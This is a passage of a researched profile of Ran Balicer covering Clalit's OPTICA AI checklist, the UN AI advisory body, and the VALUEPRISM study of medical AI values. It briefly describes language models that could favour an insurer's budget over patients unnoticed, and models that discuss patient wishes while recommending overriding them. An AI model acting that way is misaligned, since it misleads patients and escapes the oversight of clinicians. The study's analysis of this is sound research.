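In the third domain, development and performance, the reviewers would want the hit rate of one in 13 and an estimate of the carriers missed, both broken down by population group. The questions about deployment are more practical, such as who phones the patient and what the doctor sees on the screen. According to Ynet, a 2026 report for WHO found that the hepatitis C project succeeded mainly because Clalit introduced the model gradually and the system gave doctors clear explanations of its suggestions.

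Monitoring continues after launch because, as Balicer puts it, "the product itself may change", and so may the conditions in which it is used. Clalit uses a platform from the Israeli company Aidoc to run imaging algorithms from several suppliers at once, partly because it is short of radiologists. An algorithm trained on one scanner's images may do worse on images from a new scanner. The WHO report therefore recommends checking performance after every equipment upgrade and making named clinicians responsible, Ynet reports. The hepatitis C model's hit rate should fall as Clalit finds and cures the most obvious carriers.

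OPTICA's main weakness is that Clalit runs it. Clalit develops some of its AI products itself, uses them on its own members and decides whether they pass. Balicer calls OPTICA an "internal regulatory framework", but an outside regulator, unlike Clalit, would have no stake in the product. A checklist also requires answers without defining which ones are good enough, so two reviewers could both record that a model misses half the carriers, and one could approve it while the other rejected it. A public list of the products that Clalit had rejected, changed or withdrawn would be the best evidence that OPTICA affects decisions.

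Balicer also promotes OPTICA outside Israel. In AAOE's *How Organizations Can Take AI from Theory to Practice* (2025), he recommends it to other health-care leaders. Balicer writes that several countries are considering it as a basis for wider rules on AI.

### How far WHO's recognition goes

Ynet's headline calls OPTICA a "global healthcare benchmark", but the article describes it as one of four leading approaches in a report on European health systems. Jewish News' *WHO names Israeli healthcare AI model among the world’s leading approaches* also describes it as one of four. The two articles share a quotation from Balicer and much of their information, so they probably draw on one press release and should not count as independent confirmation.

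The report is almost certainly *Bridging theory and practice*, which WHO's *Data and digital health* lists as the final product of a working group in a partners' initiative run by WHO's European office. The initiative began in June 2024 and has four working groups, according to WHO's *Strategic Partners' Initiative for Data and Digital Health* (2025). The report examined 11 case studies, three of them from Israel. The working group included OPTICA because it thought other health systems could learn from it. Inclusion does not make OPTICA a WHO standard, and case studies cannot show that hospitals using the checklist harm fewer patients than those without it.

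### Opening the records to startups

Balicer also wants companies to build products with Clalit's data. According to Calcalist, he said in New York that Clalit had made a "strategic decision" to open its data to Israeli startups and so give them an edge over foreign competitors. He invited any startup that wanted this advantage to work with Clalit's experts.

A young company could test a product on the linked records of millions of people instead of spending years recruiting patients. Members could also benefit if the resulting products improve their care.

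The plan also raises questions of consent and privacy. Members gave Clalit this information to get treatment, and many would not expect a private company to profit from it. Removing names offers limited protection, because the dates of someone's operations, births and blood tests may together fit only one person. A common way to protect privacy is to let companies work only on the health fund's own computers and take away results but not records. Consent needs a separate solution, such as letting members opt out. As Calcalist reports it, Balicer did not address either issue in his invitation.

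This is in some tension with Clalit's vaccine research, where privacy rules stopped it from sharing the raw data with outside scientists. Clalit could resolve this by letting companies work only on its own computers, under close supervision. But it could then offer the same kind of access to scientists who want to recheck its findings.

A startup's product trained only on Israelis could also be inaccurate abroad, just as the foreign fracture tools that Clalit tested in 2017 underestimated the risk for Israelis. If Clalit had helped a company develop a product, its OPTICA reviewers would be judging their own colleagues' work.

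### Other projects in 2026

In 2026, Clalit announced two larger AI projects with outside funding. Neither announcement mentions Balicer, so they are better evidence of Clalit's plans than of his own work.

The first, PANDAI, is close to the subject of his doctorate. It is a European project to detect and predict pandemics with AI, and Clalit's partners include WHO and the University of Oxford, according to Wood (2026), in *Israeli health care giant chosen for landmark project*. The Jerusalem Post's *Clalit will join European AI research project tackling pandemics after COVID* reports that the European Union's research programme is the main funder of the €8 million project and chose Clalit partly for its data.

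The second is more relevant to OPTICA. In November, Google's charitable arm awarded Clalit $2 million over two years for a system that will talk to patients by phone in several languages and dialects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google.org awards Clalit $2 million to develop AI system for patient access*. It will book appointments, give follow-up guidance, and ask about symptoms before a visit to help decide how urgent the case is. Clalit plans to pilot it before offering it nationally.

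This system will use large language models and speak to patients directly, unlike the prediction models that Clalit has favoured. A doctor can reject a poor suggestion from C-Pi before it reaches the patient, but there may be no doctor listening if the new system misunderstands a caller with chest pain. Balicer says that every AI product meant for use at Clalit goes through OPTICA, so the OPTICA reviewers will have to decide how often such a mistake is acceptable and how anyone would notice it.

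## The UN advisory body and his views on AI risk, values and autonomy, 2023 to 2026

On 26 October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how countries should govern the technology together. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, including Balicer. Some of his biographies date his appointment to September. Most of the others worked for governments, universities or technology companies, including Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and James Manyika of Google, one of the two co-chairs. Balicer was the only member whose listed job was in health care.

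The body could make recommendations but had little power of its own (Henshall, 2023, *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*). It released its final report on 19 September 2024 (Mateen, 2024, *What the AI report gets right*).

That report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, argues that international work on AI leaves out most of the world. It looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Its proposals included:

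- an independent scientific panel, partly modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to publish a yearly review of AI's abilities and risks
- a policy meeting twice a year, where governments and others would compare their rules and could report serious incidents
- an exchange for AI standards, because standards bodies use words such as "fairness" and "safety" without agreeing on what they mean
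- a network of centres to share expertise, data and computing power with countries that lack them
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest

Members served in a personal capacity. The report records a majority consensus that no member had to accept in full, so it can't show what Balicer himself argued for.

The UN created the scientific panel in 2025. Lior Rokach, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University, is the only Israeli among its 40 members. Guterres told the panel that the Advisory Body's work meant it did not have to "start from zero", according to UN News' *The world is looking to you for clarity* (2026). The panel's subjects include AI's effects on health systems (UN News, 2026).

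### The risk of changing nothing

The UN report warns of "missed uses", meaning benefits that people lose because they distrust AI or lack the means to use it. Balicer makes a similar argument about medicine in *Responsible AI-driven healthcare*, an opinion article he wrote around the start of 2026. He recalls that the UN body repeatedly discussed the dangers of adopting AI carelessly and of not adopting it at all. He uses the term status quo risk for the harm done by not introducing better tools, and says people rarely measure or discuss it.

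Part of his explanation is that people forgive a human's mistake more readily than a machine's. This could easily distort decisions about medical AI. If a regulator delays a good diagnostic tool by two years, doctors will miss some illnesses it would have caught, but those cases will look like ordinary bad luck, while any harm the tool causes will be blamed on it.

Balicer cites an OECD working paper, *The Economics of Diagnostic Safety* (Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), to show the size of the status quo risk. He says that roughly 15% of diagnoses in developed countries are wrong, late or inaccurate, and that these errors cost about 17.5% of health spending. The paper does estimate the cost at 17.5%, but it gives the error rate as "up to 15%", depending on the setting. Balicer calls the figures "likely conservative", even though 15% is the top of the paper's range and not an average.

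The cost estimate has three parts:

| Type of error | Share of health spending | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or late diagnosis | 11% | Assumed to equal the cost of other harm from care |
| Overdiagnosis | 5.5% | Unnecessary tests (2.5%) and the treatment that follows (3%) |
| Underdiagnosis | 1% | A "conservative" estimate from how common it is |

The largest part, the cost of wrong and late diagnoses, is also the least well supported. Slawomirski and colleagues reused the figure they had already estimated for other harm to patients during care, 11% of health spending, apparently because an American study suggested that such diagnoses may kill more people than all other safety failures combined.

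Balicer describes the 17.5% as the cost of "human errors", but not all of them are mistakes of judgement that a better diagnostic tool would prevent. In one survey, English family doctors most often blamed late diagnoses on problems in the health system, such as poor communication with hospitals. Nearly a third of the cost comes from overdiagnosis, where doctors find and often treat abnormalities that would never have harmed the patient. AI that searches for early signs of disease could increase overdiagnosis.

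Diagnostic error would be a serious problem even at half the OECD's figure. But doctors' mistakes are a reason to adopt an AI tool only if doctors make fewer of them when they use it. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 150 of every 1,000 patients. If a tool leads them to correct 50 of those errors but also to abandon 60 correct diagnoses, they misdiagnose 160.

The evidence that Slawomirski and colleagues review is mixed. In one American study, a large language model diagnosed written cases better than doctors did, yet doctors who could consult it did no better than those who couldn't. Newer models are much stronger, but that doesn't help if doctors ignore their good advice. In Swiss emergency departments, a computer aid did not improve diagnosis. A sepsis warning tool in American hospital records missed almost 70% of the patients whom clinical teams had identified. The results for reading mammograms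 and tuberculosis X-rays were more promising.

Balicer's case is strongest where researchers have measured patient outcomes. An article in Calcalist on his appearance at the AIsrael conference describes a study of AI that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and alerts doctors to danger. Among high-risk patients, about one in 500 died of a heart problem when doctors received the alerts, compared with one in 40 in the control group. Deaths from all causes also fell, but by less.

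Balicer acknowledges that very few AI systems have gone through rigorous medical evaluation, according to Ben-Gurion University's *The Doctor of the Future Is Already Here*. The status quo argument therefore supports adopting the tools that have passed such evaluation and testing the others quickly, but it gives much weaker support for adopting medical AI in general.

### Regulation

Balicer wants more oversight of medical AI. He argues in his opinion article that thoughtful regulation enables progress, and gives OPTICA as an example. He told ICT&Health in June 2026 that governance is "still a huge gap". On a panel that December, he said that nearly half of American doctors use AI when deciding which drugs to give, and that no authority supervises the product they use.

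He is more specific about what Israel should build than about what regulators should forbid. In his article, he welcomes Israel's new National Artificial Intelligence Authority as a way to fix shortages in training, data infrastructure, computing and energy. He writes that AI needs "supervision, accountability, and clear boundaries" but does not say who would be liable when a supervised system harms a patient.

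### Whose values does the model follow?

Balicer told Calcalist that models' tendency to make things up is a serious problem, but that people talk less about the alignment problem. Value alignment is the degree to which an AI system's choices reflect the values of the people it serves. In his example, a user asks a large language model whether to perform a CT scan. The model may advise against the scan if the user says they are a doctor for an insurance company, but may recommend it if they say they are the treating doctor.

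He made the same point at a conference of HIMSS, a health technology organisation. "Algorithms are just opinions embedded in code," he said, according to Bashe in *AI Will Not Fix Health Care*.

Two different answers in the CT example aren't necessarily a fault, because an insurer's doctor may be asking whether the policy covers the scan, while a treating doctor wants to know whether it would help. The danger is that a model puts the insurer's budget ahead of the patient's health without anyone asking it to or noticing.

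Clalit can't solve this by setting the model to favor the treating doctor's view, because Clalit is both insurer and caregiver. Capitation rewards it for preventing expensive illness, but also for withholding a costly scan that would not save money later. Someone at Clalit still has to decide how much such a scan is worth.

### Measuring values with VALUEPRISM

Balicer and 13 co-authors tried to measure these hidden values in a study. One co-author was Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who appeared with him on the HIMSS panel. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) had called for an international effort to record how doctors and the public make difficult medical choices.

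*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called VALUEPRISM. It infers values from decisions because the decisions of both doctors and models often differ from their stated principles. The team later revised and retitled the paper, increasing the number of physicians from 20 to 25. The results below come from the revised version unless marked otherwise.

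The test has 50 medical dilemmas. A language model drafted them, one physician edited them, and a second physician independently approved or rejected each one. Each dilemma offers two reasonable options that conflict on at least two of four principles of medical ethics:

- autonomy: letting patients decide about their own care
- beneficence: doing what is best for the patient
- nonmaleficence: not causing harm that a doctor could have foreseen
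- justice: weighing one patient's good fairly against everyone else's

In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

The physicians answered each case once, and twelve language models, playing an experienced physician advising a patient, answered each ten times. Neither group saw which principles the options promoted or violated.

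To work out priorities from these choices, the researchers scored each option on each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates it. They subtracted the second option's score from the first's to get a difference, D, between −2 and 2. If holding the patient scores −1 on autonomy and releasing them scores +1, then D for autonomy is −2. They then found the four weights, w, that best fit all 50 decisions:

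log-odds of choosing the first option = (w × D for autonomy) + (w × D for beneficence) + (w × D for nonmaleficence) + (w × D for justice)

Each principle has its own weight, w. Someone who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, however poorly it does on the other principles, gets a high weight for autonomy.

Finally, the researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

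share of a principle = exp(w ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(w ÷ T) over all four principles)

They set T at 0.262 by simulating 500 decision-makers with known priorities and choosing the value that best recovered those priorities. With T this low, small differences in weight become large differences in share. A weight 0.5 higher than another gives nearly seven times the share, but changes the odds of a choice by a factor of only about 1.65 for each point of D. The shares can therefore make two decision-makers look further apart than their choices would.

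### What the study found

The models were much more consistent with themselves than the physicians were with one another. In the first version of the study, 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. In 21 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the 20 physicians' votes. When the researchers later stopped telling the models that they had to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option.

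Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, were further from the physicians' combined profile than 95% of the physicians were. Autonomy's share was 6.1% to 12.8% in these four models, compared with 43.7% for the physicians. Kimi K2 was not an outlier in the first version, so its status as one is less certain.

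A patient would have trouble noticing this from a model's answer, because a model can discuss the patient's wishes at length and still recommend overriding them. On average, the models' explanations mentioned 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally.

Priorities varied about as much among the models as among the physicians. But a hospital that uses one model for everyone gives its patients advice that reflects only that model's priorities. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can ask another, who may well disagree, while asking the same model again will usually produce the same answer. Chandak and colleagues call this risk a "deployment monoculture". Consulting several models might help, but somebody would have to choose them and decide how to combine their advice, which also involves a judgement about values.

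The study's main limitation is that it compared the models with only 25 physicians, all unpaid American volunteers and mostly recruited through academic medical centres. Doctors elsewhere might put less weight on autonomy, and some of the outliers might look ordinary beside them. The study also compared models with doctors rather than with patients, who live with the decisions. Clalit could not assume that the results hold for Israelis without repeating the study in Israel.

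When other physicians rescored the options, the models' ranking by distance from the panel stayed largely the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The study is therefore better evidence of which models differ from these doctors than of each model's top principle. OpenAI paid for part of the research, though the unfavourable result for its GPT 5.2 is somewhat reassuring.

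The study did not test Balicer's CT example, because every model had the same role. Rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of answers, while rerunning the same case changed 3%. This suggests that wording alone matters little, but telling a model it is helping an insurer gives it new information about whose interests count. Researchers could test the example by running the same 50 cases twice, once with each role.

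### From adviser to caregiver

In his opinion article, Balicer describes AI taking over more of the doctor's role in three steps. It began as a "whisperer" that advises doctors, as C-Pi does. It has since become a "navigator" that helps set priorities and directs patients to the right kind of care. He writes that it will soon act as a "frontline caregiver" in simple, low-risk cases, and that health services should supervise it as they would a colleague or trainee.

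In other statements, he emphasised the doctor's role more. He told ICT&Health in June 2026 that "the physician still makes the final decision". According to the undated article from Ben-Gurion University, he thinks human oversight will largely remain essential because doctors need to check that a recommendation is accurate and suits the patient's life and preferences. The article also reports that he expects some AI systems to carry out defined tasks directly with patients.

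Balicer moderated a panel in December 2026. Ynet published the account of it in partnership with Reboot, a forum where Balicer is scientific director, so it is not independent reporting. David Zeltser, deputy director for research and development at Tel Aviv's Ichilov hospital, said that hospitals could not stop staff from using AI and should train them to use it well. He added that the treating clinician always makes the final decision and that, for now, the tools only advise.

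Balicer said that AI would not remain just an adviser for long, and that people could not count on a doctor, nurse or pharmacist always making the decision. He predicted that autonomous systems would be talking to patients and giving them recommendations within two to three years, or by about the end of 2029.

The two men may have disagreed less than it seems, since Zeltser was describing the present and Balicer the future. Balicer's forecast also depends on what counts as autonomous. Ynet reports that more than a third of the public uses AI tools for medical questions, so systems that advise patients without a doctor already exist. Balicer presumably meant systems that health services provide. His forecast could be compatible with human oversight if doctors reviewed a sample of conversations afterwards, but that would protect patients much less than having a doctor approve each recommendation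 before the patient sees it.

A system that holds a conversation would almost certainly use a large language model, the kind of AI that Balicer trusts least. The trade publication HBI reported his earlier view that generative AI had many issues and that older models already predicted well. In the Ben-Gurion article, he also describes made-up facts, bias and inconsistent answers as unresolved problems. His forecast therefore depends on developers fixing these problems within a few years, or on health services using such systems despite them.

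### Can doctors still check the machine?

Giving a doctor the final say protects patients only if the doctor can spot a bad recommendation. Shahar Shelly of Rambam hospital in Haifa warned in October 2026 that doctors may lose the ability to think without help. Shelly suggested designing systems that require the doctor to complete one step of each decision alone, Ynet reported. Hadar (2026), in *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI* ("First interpret it yourselves, then turn to AI"), reports that other senior figures in Israeli health care fear that trainees will lose skills and that doctors will approve AI recommendations without scrutiny.

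Balicer predicts that reading a scan without AI will soon count as substandard care and could expose a doctor to malpractice claims, according to Ynetnews' *Doctors who skip AI in imaging could face malpractice risk, expert warns*. His evidence for such a rule is strongest in imaging. But a doctor who fears being sued for ignoring AI may also hesitate to overrule it, even when it is wrong.

Dina Ben Yehuda, who heads haematology at Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem, argued on the December panel that compassion is itself a treatment, with physical effects on the patient, and worried that medicine could lose it. Balicer thinks that AI will have the opposite effect, because bureaucracy keeps doctors from their patients today. He told Calcalist that AI would take over the technical work and leave doctors time to look patients in the eye and talk to them.

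Sigal Dadon-Levi, chief executive of Maccabi, another Israeli health fund, said at the conference Ynetnews covered that its doctors spend up to 40% of their time on documentation. But health funds could also use any time they free up to book more appointments. They will be under pressure to do so because doctors and nurses are in short supply, which Balicer gives as one of Clalit's reasons for turning to predictive care.
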